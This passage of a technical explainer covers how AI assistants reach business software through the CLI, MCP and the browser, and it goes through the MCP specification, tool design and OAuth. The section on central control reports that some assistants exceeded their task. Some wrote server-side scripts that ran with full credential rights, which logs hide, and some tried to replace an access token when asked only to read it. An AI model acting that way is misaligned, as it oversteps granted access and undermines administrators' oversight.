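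As with `dispatch`, approving such a tool once allows nearly every action. Narrow tools lower the success rate, but they let the person approving them see what the assistant is about to do. This is another reason to keep generic access for reading and use specific tools for important changes, as long as those tools accept all the fields.

A terminal still has some advantages that these tasks rarely tested. An assistant can use it to save a long result to a file and read only the relevant lines, or to change 200 records with one short script where a generic tool would need 200 calls. It can also keep notes for later tasks. When Sonnet could save what it had learned about ServiceNow's API, the average cost fell by 44%.

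Most of the tasks took only a handful of API calls on one platform, so they were easier than the sales manager's request, which spans two. Even so, no route was dependable. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types with ten variations each. Using a terminal, Opus completed all ten variations for only 41% of the types, and Sonnet for 9%. Both Claude models did somewhat better on this measure with the browser, while the other two models did worse.

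### Where the browser is the shorter path

Some operations take effect only inside a browser session. One example is impersonation in ServiceNow, which lets an administrator act as another user. Assistants using a terminal failed every impersonation task. They called what looked like the right API endpoint and received a success response, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies held by the browser. Assistants using a browser opened the user menu, chose the person and succeeded 95% of the time.

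The browser also did better on GitLab's one-click actions, such as following a user or starring a project, by 81% to 71%. An API call for the same action first requires the identifier of the user or project. The browser had a smaller lead on questions whose answers GitLab already displays, such as who has contributed most to a project. The terminal assistants had to work those answers out from the project's history. Both routes succeeded less than 40% of the time at reading figures from ServiceNow's dashboard charts, although that task seems well suited to a browser.

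Bechard and colleagues explain that ServiceNow's public API can't build the workflows that people draw in its drag-and-drop editor, so an assistant without a browser can't build them reliably. Their benchmark doesn't include any tasks of this kind.

These are exceptions. The browser used 1.5 to 21 times as many text tokens as the terminal in every category of task except sorting ServiceNow lists. When given both routes, Sonnet chose between them badly. It used the browser for 82% of its actions despite instructions to prefer the terminal for data, and sometimes took 30 to 50 browser actions to set a filter that needed only a few API requests. On ServiceNow, its costs rose from $0.78 to $3.02 per task with no gain in success. Opus did better with both routes, and its success rate rose from 79% to 83% for an extra 63 cents per task. A customer who wants the browser as a fallback should probably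 specify which jobs it is for, especially with a weaker model.

The researchers recommend that vendors make everything a user can do on screen possible through the API. This is good advice when the vendor wants assistants to do the job.

### The program that runs the model

The second study, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), found large differences in cost that were unrelated to the interface. It compared seven scaffoldings, which are applications that run the model, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. MCP calls this application the host.

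In every run, the assistant had to find a reported problem on GitHub, apply a supplied fix on a separate branch, open a request to merge it and count the files in a folder. The researchers then inspected the project to see what the assistant had actually done. Five of the seven scaffoldings could use either GitHub's MCP server or its CLI, while pi and Tau could use only the CLI. The researchers tested five models, though not in every combination.

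In 13 cases, the same scaffolding and model finished the job with both MCP and the command line (CLI). The MCP runs sent the model between 0.43 and 29 times as many text tokens as the CLI runs, with a median of 0.93, so MCP typically used slightly fewer. Identical runs often differed by a factor of about 1.5, and nine of the 13 ratios fall within that range. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive, which seems right. They had earlier argued for small custom assistants built around the command line, and they designed the study partly to measure how many tokens MCP's catalogue adds. They published the result even though it didn't give them that measurement.

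MCP and the CLI each failed in three of 19 runs, and each succeeded in 25 of 29 runs in a partial repeat of the experiment. The failed MCP runs were more expensive, accounting for 12.9% of MCP spending, against 2.2% for the CLI. The difference is about 35 cents across six failures, so it could easily be chance. Still, excluding the smallest model, MCP failed in three of 14 runs and the CLI in one. One combination of scaffolding and model never finished the job with MCP in four attempts.

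A mistake by the researchers shows how easily such figures can be distorted. They had written one MCP server's credential in the wrong form, so GitHub rejected every call, but the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Before they corrected the mistake, the share of money that MCP appeared to waste was above 40%.

The amount of text sent to the model varied far more between scaffoldings than between interfaces. With no MCP server attached, Claude Code sent the model 28 times as much text as pi for the same job. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation, finished the job with 17,416 text tokens under Tau and 2.4 million under Codex with MCP. One likely cause is how the scaffolding handles the tool catalogue. Four of the five sent descriptions of all 44 GitHub tools every time, while the fifth, Hermes, sent seven and fetched others on request.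 The median MCP job took 71,000 text tokens with Hermes and 217,000 with the rest. Only Hermes worked this way, so something else about it could explain the difference.

An earlier version of the experiment, which left assistants free to reach GitHub by other means, also raises doubts about many informal comparisons. In 21 runs with the MCP server attached, assistants used only the MCP tools in six and only the terminal in another six. Without checking which tools the assistant used, a tester may count CLI work as MCP work, or the other way round.

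The study's main weakness is that it covers only one task, in a domain that suits the CLI unusually well. Models are trained on thousands of examples of `git` and `gh`, but probably on none of a command-line program that a payroll vendor released last month.

### The same operations presented in two ways

A third study, *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026), removed differences in both tools and scaffolding. It defined each operation once and presented it to the model either as an MCP-style tool with named arguments or as a typed command. The same code then checked and ran whatever the model chose. Any difference in the results had to come from how the interface described the operations, required the model to write them, or reported errors.

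The differences between the CLI and MCP were large, but neither was consistently better. The researchers tested six models in three simulated settings: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In their results, the CLI scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and setting, and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B scored 57 with the CLI and 20 with MCP on household chores, but 60 with the CLI and 64 with MCP on shopping. With MCP, it used 55,000 more tokens per household task than with the CLI, but 35,000 fewer per shopping task. The larger Qwen3-32B, by contrast, did better with MCP on household chores.

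The researchers traced some failures to models that chose the right operation but wrote the request incorrectly. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash fix the form of such a request without reconsidering the operation, its scores rose with both interfaces, by up to 9 points.

None of this involves business software, and four of the six models are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The scores of the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, differed by less than four points between the interfaces in every setting, so capable models may be less sensitive to presentation. The study's CLI tests the notation fairly, but unlike a real terminal, it accepted only a fixed set of commands. The models therefore couldn't write scripts or draw on years of examples of familiar programs, which are two of the best reasons to use a command line.

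### Why the results disagree

The three studies conflict less than they appear to, because each changed different things. ServiceNow's researchers compared a complete API with incomplete sets of tools, and the tools performed much worse. When they supplied one flexible tool instead, nearly all of the gap disappeared. Alier Forment and colleagues used an MCP server and a CLI that could both do the whole job, and found no consistent difference in cost or success. Shi and colleagues kept the operations identical and found that notation still matters, but the better notation depends on the model and the task.

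When someone reports that a CLI beat MCP, the most likely explanation is that the MCP server lacked an operation or a field, or that the assistant sent a large catalogue of tools with a small question. The protocol itself probably has only a small effect. The vendor can add the missing operation or field. How much of the catalogue is sent depends mostly on the assistant, which the customer chooses, but the vendor can make the catalogue smaller by publishing fewer, more general tools.

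This also explains why estimates of MCP's overhead can range from nothing to 35-fold. Alier Forment and colleagues put the published range at roughly 3 to 35 times and note that nobody can reproduce those tests from the details given. The ratio will be very high for a one-line question sent with 93 tool descriptions and may be close to one for a long job in an assistant that loads descriptions on demand, and both measurements can be correct.

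### Central control

Cost is a minor consideration for many companies, which care more about being able to see and limit what assistants do. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) recommend a CLI for a developer's own machine and MCP wherever the assistant reaches systems that an organisation must govern. They all work at Microsoft, and their paper is an argument with worked examples rather than an experiment.

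The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison behind it unfairly favors MCP. The comparison assumes that a CLI comes with unrestricted use of the computer and that an MCP server is properly configured, so the CLI fails almost every security requirement by definition. It also credits MCP with meeting six compliance standards, but compliance depends on how a company sets up and runs its servers, not on the protocol alone. The estimate that MCP becomes cheaper overall at around five users comes from a cost model and is not tested.

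Bechard and colleagues argue that the credential matters more than the interface. An assistant with a terminal can do little harm if its credential is read-only, it runs in an isolated environment that can reach only the vendor, and separate software attaches the credential to each request. Their results also show that a short list of tools protects less than it seems to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP assistant had no suitable tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script on the server, and the script ran with all the rights of the assistant's credential. An administrator would find that harder to spot in the logs than a plain API request.

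Assistants using the terminal, though, attempted 3.3 changes per task, compared with 1.2 for those with MCP tools, and the platform rejected 31% of their attempts, compared with 2%. Many of these attempts were retries of the same request. When asked only for the access token of a GitLab news feed, three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. Such mistakes were rare, but they are a good reason to give an assistant using the terminal fewer permissions than its user has.

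Scalekit suggests basing the choice on whom the assistant acts for. A CLI works well for a developer who automates personal work and can use a personal login. A product that acts for the employees of several customers needs separate credentials for each person, and MCP has a standard way to obtain them. MCP also makes administration easier, because an administrator with a remote server can change the available tools for everybody at once, whereas a CLI may be installed on 500 laptops in several versions.

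### A choice by user and task

The table assumes that the vendor's API covers the job unless it states otherwise.

| User and task | Need for central control | Suggested route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer working on their own projects, in a product with a well-known CLI | Low | CLI | The model already knows the commands, and the developer is there to notice mistakes |
| An office worker reading and updating records in several products | High | MCP servers run by the vendors | The worker needs no terminal, and an administrator can choose the tools |
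| An analyst with varied questions that nobody can predict | Medium to high | MCP with a generic, read-only tool | Narrow tools would leave many questions unanswerable |
| A technical team correcting thousands of records | High | A script that calls the API, with a restricted credential | One script replaces thousands of separate tool calls, and a colleague can review it first |
| A fixed job that runs every night | High | A conventional program that calls the API | The steps don't change, so a model has little to decide |
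| A software company whose assistant acts for many customers | High | MCP, or the API with OAuth | Each person has to grant access separately |
| An occasional task that exists only on screen | Depends on the task | Browser, with a person watching | No other route can do it |

The sales manager's request fits the second row. Her assistant is a chat product, the request crosses two vendors' systems, and her firm's administrator will want to decide what the assistant can change. If she makes the same request every Monday, the fifth row fits better, because matching renewals to urgent cases and creating one task per company needs no judgement once somebody has written down the rules. To save her from asking each week, the assistant could write that program for the firm's developers to check.

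## Building an MCP server on top of an existing product

To handle the sales manager's request, the vendor of the customer database needs an MCP server in front of its existing API. The server turns each tool call into one or more API requests and returns the results in a form the model can use. The protocol's SDKs handle most of the message format. *Model Context Protocol* reports that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization (logins and permissions). Even when authorization works perfectly, the server fails if its tools' functions are unclear to the model.

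### One call under the July 2026 specification

The current version of the protocol is named 2026-07-28, after its release date. The manager's assistant may begin with `server/discover`, a request that returns the protocol versions the server supports, its capabilities and any plain-language instructions the vendor has written for the model. Every server must answer this request, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) doesn't require the assistant to send it. An assistant that skips the request and uses an unsupported version gets an error listing the supported ones.

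The assistant then sends `tools/list` and receives the tool catalogue, along with two hints about reusing it. `ttlMs` is the list's lifetime in milliseconds, so 300000 means five minutes. `cacheScope` is "public" if everyone gets the same list and "private" if the list depends on the user. If the vendor hides administrative tools from ordinary staff but marks the list public by mistake, a shared gateway could give the manager an administrator's catalogue. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) forbids servers to rely on `cacheScope` for access control. The official Python SDK marks every list private with a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. This is safe, but it gives assistants no reason to keep the list, so most vendors will want to change it.

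Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends listing tools in a fixed order. Model providers usually discount repeated text only if it is the same from the beginning, so changing the order of the tools can lose the discount.

To create the first follow-up task, the assistant sends this request:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.crm.example
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_task
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
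Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN_GOES_HERE
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_task",
   "arguments": {"company_id": "C-1042",
                 "title": "Call before renewal",
                 "due": "2026-12-11",
                 "request_key": "renewal-C-1042-2026-12"},
   "_meta": {
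     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}}}}
```

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat the method and name from the request body, so a gateway can count, route or block calls to `create_task` without reading the data in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request whose headers and body disagree. Otherwise someone could get a `delete_company` call past a gateway by putting `search_companies` in the header.

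The `_meta` block describes the assistant. The `elicitation` entry means the assistant can show its user a question from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the capabilities, and a server must refuse a request that lacks either. The sample request in the protocol's release announcement lacks both, so developers shouldn't copy it.

If the call succeeds, the server returns a result with the type `complete` and a line of text such as "Created task T-5518 for C-1042". It can also include the same information as structured data, which is easier for other programs to use.

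### Why the protocol dropped sessions

Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, the assistant first had to send an `initialize` request. The server replied with a session identifier, which the assistant attached to every later request. Model Context Protocol explains that this tied the assistant to whichever copy of the server had issued the identifier.

A vendor with many customers runs many copies of its server, and a load balancer spreads the requests among them. When the protocol used sessions, the load balancer had to send each assistant back to the same copy, or all the copies had to share a store of session data. The July version has no handshake or session identifier. Each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer.

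Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that stateless MCP let GitHub remove a session database that it had written to whenever an assistant connected and read on every request. GitHub also stopped inspecting the body of each request, because the headers now contain what it needs for logging and for detecting leaked passwords and keys. The main SDKs still work with older assistants, so most vendors can upgrade without cutting anybody off.

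The change affects tool design because an assistant can no longer resume an interrupted reply. If the connection breaks, the Model Context Protocol requires the assistant to send the call again as a new request, even though the server may already have carried out the first one.

Some jobs still require the server to store data between calls. Suppose the vendor wants the manager to check all three follow-up tasks before the database saves any of them. A `start_draft` tool could return an identifier, or handle, such as `draft_8f2k`. The model would then pass this handle to `add_task` three times and to `save_draft` once. The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary argument.

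The protocol's maintainers say, without giving measurements, that handles work better than hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another. A model can lose a handle, for example when the application shortens a long conversation. The vendor should therefore state in the tool's description how long a draft lasts, and answer calls that use an expired handle with an error that includes an instruction to start a new draft. The server also has to check on every call that the user has permission to open the draft because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, knowing an identifier is no evidence of permission to use it.

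### Asking the user a question partway through

Now suppose that `create_task` finds an open renewal task for the same company, which a colleague created last week. The server needs to ask the manager whether to add another. The July version handles this with a multi round-trip request:

1. The server ends the call without creating anything. Its result has the type `input_required` and contains the question, together with `requestState`, a string in which the server records what it needs to continue.
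2. The assistant shows the manager the question, and she answers it.
3. The assistant repeats the original call with a new `id`, her answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
4. Any copy of the server reads the string, finishes the job and returns an ordinary result.

Previously, to ask a user a question, an MCP server had to keep a connection open and send its own request. Supabase, which hosts databases, ran its server without sessions, so it couldn't easily do this. It now plans to have its tools ask users to confirm the price of a new project or a query that would delete data.

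The `requestState` string passes through the assistant, where somebody could alter it. If the string affects permissions or business rules, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the server to protect it, for example with a cryptographic signature, and to reject any string that fails the check. The server should also tie the string to one user and one original request, and make it expire quickly. These precautions don't stop the same user from sending a valid string twice before it expires. If one "yes" must create only one task, the server has to record that it has already used the answer.

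Vendors shouldn't treat the answer as proof that the manager saw the question, since the server receives only what the assistant sends back. Some assistants can't display questions. For those, `create_task` could return an error message with an explanation of the conflict and an instruction for the model to ask the manager in the conversation.

### Long jobs and interactive displays

If the manager asks which equipment models have caused the most urgent cases in five years, the ticketing system may need ten minutes to answer. MCP has an extension for long-running jobs called Tasks, which is unrelated to the manager's follow-up tasks.

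The assistant declares in its request that it supports the extension, and the server decides whether the call needs it. If so, the server stores the job and returns an identifier, an initial status and a suggested interval for checking back. The assistant then sends `tasks/get` at that interval until the job ends. If the server needs more input in the meantime, the assistant provides it through `tasks/update`. The assistant can also send `tasks/cancel`, but the Model Context Protocol allows the server to finish the job anyway.

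According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol SDK for C#, these jobs end as "completed" even when the tool reported an error, and "failed" covers only errors in the protocol itself. A vendor's dashboard that counts jobs marked "failed" will therefore miss most of the failures that matter to the customer.

Support for Tasks varies between assistants, and a server must not return a task to an assistant that hasn't declared support. To serve every assistant, a vendor can instead offer two ordinary tools, `start_report` and `get_report`. The first returns a handle, which the assistant passes to the second to get the report.

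MCP Apps, the other official extension in the July release, lets a server supply a small web page that the assistant displays inside the conversation. For example, the database vendor could show the 14 companies as a table with tick boxes. The tool specifies its page in advance, so the assistant's maker can inspect the page before anyone uses it. The assistant displays the page in a sandboxed frame, which restricts the page's access to everything around it, and anything the manager clicks goes through the same consent checks as a direct tool call. Model Context Protocol (2026) credits two earlier projects, MCP-UI and OpenAI's Apps SDK, with the design. Because some assistants show only text, the tool's ordinary result should make sense without the page.

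### What vendors should stop using

The July release marks several features as deprecated, which means that they still work but new servers shouldn't adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the replacements:

- Roots let an assistant tell a server which folders to work in. A tool argument can do this instead.
- Sampling let a server borrow the assistant's model to generate text. The vendor should now call a model provider directly.
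- Logging sent a server's log messages to the assistant. Ordinary monitoring software replaces it.
- Dynamic Client Registration, a way for assistants to introduce themselves to a login system, gives way to a newer method.

A deprecated feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can't remove these four until the first release on or after 28 July 2027, which rules out the version due in March 2027. The Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* allows as little as 90 days if a feature has a serious security flaw that nobody can fix in place.

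The release announcement gives vendors a year to stop using the old HTTP+SSE method of connecting to remote servers, but the list of deprecated features allows its removal three months after the new policy becomes final. A vendor that still uses it should plan for the earlier date.

The twelve-month rule covers the core specification, so vendors can't count on it for Tasks or MCP Apps. The first version of Tasks appeared in November 2025 as an experiment, and everyone who built on it had to migrate eight months later.

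### Deciding how much each tool does

A vendor can start designing its tools by listing 20 or 30 real user requests and the API calls each would need. The quickest way to cover them is to publish one tool for each endpoint, meaning each operation the API offers. Microsoft and Amazon sell services that generate such tools automatically. But Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) warn in *AT-AT* that a model that can call a tool may not be able to use it well.

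A simulated telephone company provides a good example. A customer's mobile data had stopped working, and the assistant looked up the account by phone number. The tool returned three line identifiers. The assistant checked the first, didn't notice that it had a different phone number, changed the settings on the wrong line and gave up. It stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 attempts with the original tools, but found the right line in all five attempts with a new tool that looked up a line directly by its phone number.

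In the sales manager's example, finding contracts by renewal date always leads to looking up each company's name, so `search_companies` should do both. Searching for cases and creating tasks should stay separate, because the manager may want to see the cases first. A general, read-only tool can cover questions nobody anticipated.

### Names, descriptions and arguments

A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server. Two vendors may both publish a tool named `search`, and the assistant then has to tell them apart, so `search_cases` is a better choice. Here is a definition for the tool in the example:

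```
{"name": "create_task",
 "description": "Create one follow-up task for one company. The task
   appears in the user's task list. Does not email the buyer. To change
   an existing task, use update_task.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "company_id": {"type": "string",
       "description": "Identifier from search_companies, such as C-1042.
         Do not use the company's name."},
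     "title": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 120},
     "due": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD, today or later"},
     "request_key": {"type": "string",
       "description": "Any unique text. Reuse it when repeating a request."}},
   "required": ["company_id", "title", "due", "request_key"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

The line breaks inside the descriptions are only for legibility. The schema lets the server reject a call with a missing date or an invented argument before acting on it, but the schema can't detect when a valid identifier belongs to the wrong company.

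Netflix, where Ravichandran and colleagues work, found it useful for a tool's description to cover what the tool doesn't do as well as what it does. On one of its internal servers, assistants kept using a document search to look for live incidents, so Netflix changed the description to say that the tool covers only indexed documents, code and discussions. It also added an instruction not to repeat nearly identical searches after finding nothing.

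Hasan and colleagues, cited by Ravichandran and colleagues, studied 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the tool descriptions. Fuller descriptions raised the typical success rate but also made assistants take more steps. Longer descriptions also cost more money every time the model runs, so each sentence should prevent a mistake that somebody has seen or has good reason to expect.

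The leasing firm's rule of one task per company doesn't belong in this description, because the vendor's other customers may want one task per case. The firm can put the rule in a custom server or a skill.

### Results and error messages

A good result contains what the model needs for its next decision. In another of the simulations, an airline customer demanded a refund for a booking, claiming to have made it 10 hours earlier. It was actually 13 days old. When the lookup tool returned only the booking date, the assistant believed the customer and paid the refund. When the tool also returned the hours since booking and whether that was under 24, the assistant refused. The assistant had been given the current time in both cases. Similarly, `search_companies` could return "renews in 23 days" beside the renewal date.

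Everything else in a result adds tokens for the model to process. Suppose each field takes eight text tokens. Sixty fields for each of 14 companies come to 6,720 tokens, and the application sends them to the model three times before the job ends, for a total of 20,160. Returning four fields per company would reduce the total to 1,344.

The tool should page large results and state when it has left some out. A message such as "Showing 50 of 214 companies; repeat with cursor `p2` for more" is enough. If the tool silently stops at ten of fourteen companies, the manager's assistant will miss four and report that it has finished.

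MCP has two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover faults such as an unknown tool name, which a model can rarely fix. Tool execution errors arrive as ordinary results with `isError` set to true, and the assistant should pass them to the model. Most mistakes in business software should be reported as tool execution errors, with enough detail for the model to fix them. If the model writes the due date as 11/12/2026, the server could just pass on the API's "400 Bad Request", but a better message is "`due` must be YYYY-MM-DD. You sent 11/12/2026. Today is 2026-12-07." The model can then correct the date and try again without involving the manager.

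The worst errors look like successes. If the manager can't access one region's support cases, `search_cases` might return an empty list for companies in that region. The assistant would conclude that they have no urgent cases and create no tasks. Netflix had the same problem with a tool that searches chat channels, and added guidance on telling a search that found nothing from a channel the assistant couldn't read. A vendor may not want to reveal that hidden records exist, but it can usually say which regions a search covered.

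### Making a repeated call harmless

Suppose the database creates task T-5518 and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The assistant sends the call again with a new `id`, which the protocol requires. The server can't recognise the repeat from the `id`, so without some other precaution it creates a second task.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key (`request_key` in the example), a value that stays the same when a program repeats a request. The database stores the key with the new task, and if the same user sends the key again, the server returns T-5518 instead of creating another task. If the key arrives with different arguments, the server should return an error, because the model has probably reused an old key by mistake.

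This works well when the application resends the call, since it copies the arguments exactly, but less well when the model itself retries, because it may write a new key despite the instructions. A stronger safeguard is a rule based on the business data, such as allowing only one open renewal task per contract, whatever the key. The database has to enforce this rule when it saves the task. If the server only searches for an existing task first, two simultaneous calls can both find nothing and each create one.

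Updates are easier to make safe to repeat. Setting a due date to 11 December twice has the same result as setting it once, but moving it back by a week twice shifts it by two weeks, so a tool should take the new value rather than the size of the change. When a tool asks the user a question, the answer arrives with a repeat of the whole call. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, therefore advises vendors to ask before completing any purchase, deletion or other outside change.

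### Improving tools from recorded runs

Even careful developers can't foresee every way a model will misread a tool. AT-AT, a program built by Ravichandran and colleagues, automates the work of reading the failures and fixing the tools. It gives a coding assistant the tools' source code and the transcripts of earlier runs, each marked with its outcome. The coding assistant looks for places where the tools hindered the model, then edits the tools' descriptions and, if permitted, their code. It may not change a tool's name or arguments, because other software depends on them.

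The researchers tested the results on simulated customer service tasks that the coding assistant hadn't seen, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-4.1 played the service agent.

| Simulated business | Original tools | Descriptions and code edited | Only descriptions edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

Only the telecom gain from editing both was large enough to rule out chance. Editing descriptions alone helped little, which suggests that what a tool returns matters more than how it is described. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the version limited to descriptions also received the transcripts in a less convenient form.

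The retail results show how much such scores vary by chance. One rival method left the retail tools unchanged and still scored 0.9 points below the original. Better tools also can't do much about most of the retail failures, because the model made mistakes in its reasoning after the tools had returned the right information.

A vendor has to serve many assistants, so the most relevant test used five different models as the service agent. The average score rose 1.7 points for the airline and 2.6 for retail, and fell 0.8 for telecom, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Tools tuned to the failures of one model may not help the others.

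Netflix also tried AT-AT on three MCP servers that its staff use, editing only the descriptions. The number of tool calls fell by 24% to 33%, and the cost per session by 18% to 38%. On one server, the assistant completed eight of 11 test tasks, up from six. On the other two, the number didn't change, and on one of those it stayed at zero. The tests had only five to 11 tasks per server and a model judged the answers, so the lower costs are more convincing than the two extra successes. The editing cost between $1.34 and $7.68 per server. At the measured savings, it pays for itself after about seven sessions on one server and 145 on another.

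Netflix had an advantage over most vendors because it could see whole conversations. The database vendor sees the calls to its own server but not what the manager asked for or whether she was satisfied. To find out, it would have to run its own test requests or ask customers for transcripts that contain their business data.

### Loading tools on demand

An assistant connected to several products may have hundreds of tools. The application can give the model only the tools' names, or a search tool, and load full descriptions when they are needed, as Claude Code does. A vendor can also build this into the server, as Salesforce does with `discover` and `describe`.

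The invented catalogue described earlier, with 44 tools at 250 text tokens each, uses 11,000 text tokens per run of the model. A list of short names might take 660, and three full descriptions another 750, for a total of 1,410. In the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, the one application that worked this way typically used about a third as many text tokens as the others, though this method may not be the only reason.

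Loading tool descriptions on demand isn't worthwhile with a small catalogue. The descriptions of five tools take only 1,250 text tokens per run, or 5,000 over the four runs of the manager's request. If searching for tools adds two runs and each rereads a 5,000-token conversation, the search uses 10,000 tokens, twice as many as the whole catalogue. An application that inserts new descriptions near the start of the text can also lose the discount for repeated text.

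The more serious failure is a search that misses the right tool. If the ticketing vendor's description contains only the term "incidents" and the model searches for "support cases", the model may treat the operation as unavailable. Vendors can reduce this risk by including their users' terms in tool descriptions.

### Calling tools from code

In the ordinary loop, every result passes through the model, even if the model only copies it into the next call. Some applications let the model write a short program that calls the tools as functions. The program runs in an isolated environment, and the model sees only what the program prints. For the manager's request, it might look like this:

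```
companies = crm.search_companies(renews_from="2026-12-07",
                                 renews_to="2027-01-06")
cases = tickets.search_cases(company_ids=[c["id"] for c in companies],
                             priority="urgent", status="open")
for company_id in {case["company_id"] for case in cases}:
    crm.create_task(company_id=company_id, title="Call before renewal",
                    due="2026-12-11",
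                    request_key=f"renewal-{company_id}-2026-12")
```

The curly brackets in the third statement remove duplicates, so five cases at three companies produce three tasks, and the model no longer has to count correctly.

The saving depends on how much data the program keeps away from the model. If the five-year question involves 3,000 cases of 100 text tokens each, the model would have to read 300,000 text tokens to go through them all, while a program could count the cases and print a 20-row table. The manager's own request involves 14 companies and five cases, so the saving would be small. Code can even cost more on short jobs, as the terminal did compared with a single API tool in ServiceNow's tests.

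Vendors can make their tools easier to use from code by publishing an output schema, a formal description of the fields in each result. Without one, the model has to run the tool once to get the field names, or it may write `companyId` where the field is `company_id`.

A program also runs as written even when its results are odd. The example works only if both vendors use the same company identifiers. If the ticketing system has its own, the search returns nothing, the loop never runs, and the program ends without reporting an error or creating a task. A model that read the results might have flagged that none of the 14 companies had a case. Approval also becomes harder, because the manager may see one request to run a program instead of three requests to create tasks. The application can still pause at each `create_task` call inside the program, but its developer has to build that in.

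## Connecting an assistant to a company's accounts

The database vendor's server runs `create_task` only if the request carries a valid access token. The sales manager's assistant needs one token for the customer database and another for the ticketing system, and it has to get both without learning her passwords. MCP uses OAuth for this, though it also lets a vendor publish a server with no login. The OAuth rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply only to servers that assistants reach over HTTP. A local server instead reads its credential from settings on the user's computer.

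### What OAuth does

Without OAuth, the manager would have to give the assistant her database password. The assistant could then do anything she can, including changing the password. The vendor's logs wouldn't show which of them had made a change. To cut off the assistant's access, she would have to change her password, which would also lock out every other program that used it.

OAuth adds an authorization server, a service that checks who the manager is, asks for her consent and issues the access token. She types her password only into this service, which the vendor may run itself or get from another company. The access token carries named permissions, called scopes, and the vendor can usually cancel it before it expires without changing her password.

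Anyone with an ordinary access token can use it. Much of the sign-in procedure therefore exists to control who can get a token and where it works.

### The sign-in, step by step

When the manager first switches on the database connector, this happens:

1. The assistant sends a request without an access token. The server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. The refusal includes the address of a short metadata file and, in most cases, the scopes that the request needs.
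2. The assistant fetches the file, which lists the authorization servers that issue access tokens for this MCP server. It picks one and fetches a second file from there, with the addresses for signing in and for collecting access tokens. It also records the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. The assistant needs a client ID, a value that tells the authorization server which program is asking. It may already have one, or it may have to register.
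4. The assistant generates a long random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser. The link contains a hash of the secret, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret itself.
5. The manager signs in, sees which program wants access and approves.
6. The authorization server redirects her browser to the assistant's return address and adds a short-lived code.
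7. The assistant sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the fingerprint from step 4 and returns an access token.
8. The assistant repeats its first request, this time with the access token.

The link in step 4 might look like this, with line breaks added:

```
https://login.crm.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
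  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &scope=companies%3Aread%20tasks%3Awrite
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.crm.example%2Fmcp
  &code_challenge=HASH_OF_THE_SECRET
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=RANDOM_VALUE
```

The authorization code passes through the browser, where other software might read it. A safeguard called PKCE stops a thief from getting an access token with the code alone, because the exchange also requires a secret that never passes through the browser. MCP requires PKCE, and an assistant must stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for it.

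The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. If the manager later asks for something her access token doesn't cover, the server returns status 403 with the missing scopes. The assistant can then ask her to approve them, and it should include her existing scopes in the request so that she doesn't lose any.

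### Why each access token works at only one server

Suppose the leasing firm also connects a meeting-notes product, which uses the same firm-run authorization server as the customer database. The notes server receives one of the manager's access tokens with every request. If the database accepted any access token from that authorization server, a dishonest employee at the notes company could use the manager's token to download the list of buyers.

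The `resource` value in the link prevents this by naming the MCP server that the access token is for. The authorization server should write that name into the token as its audience, and the database's server must then reject any token with a different audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says this binding of token to server works only where the authorization server supports it. A vendor can easily test whether its server rejects tokens meant for other services by sending it one.

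MCP forbids a server built on an existing API from simply forwarding the access tokens an assistant sends. Vendors will be tempted to do this because the API already accepts access tokens. The rule exists because forwarding can turn the server into a confused deputy, a trusted program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. If the server forwards a stolen token without checking it, the API receives a request from a server it trusts and may return the data.

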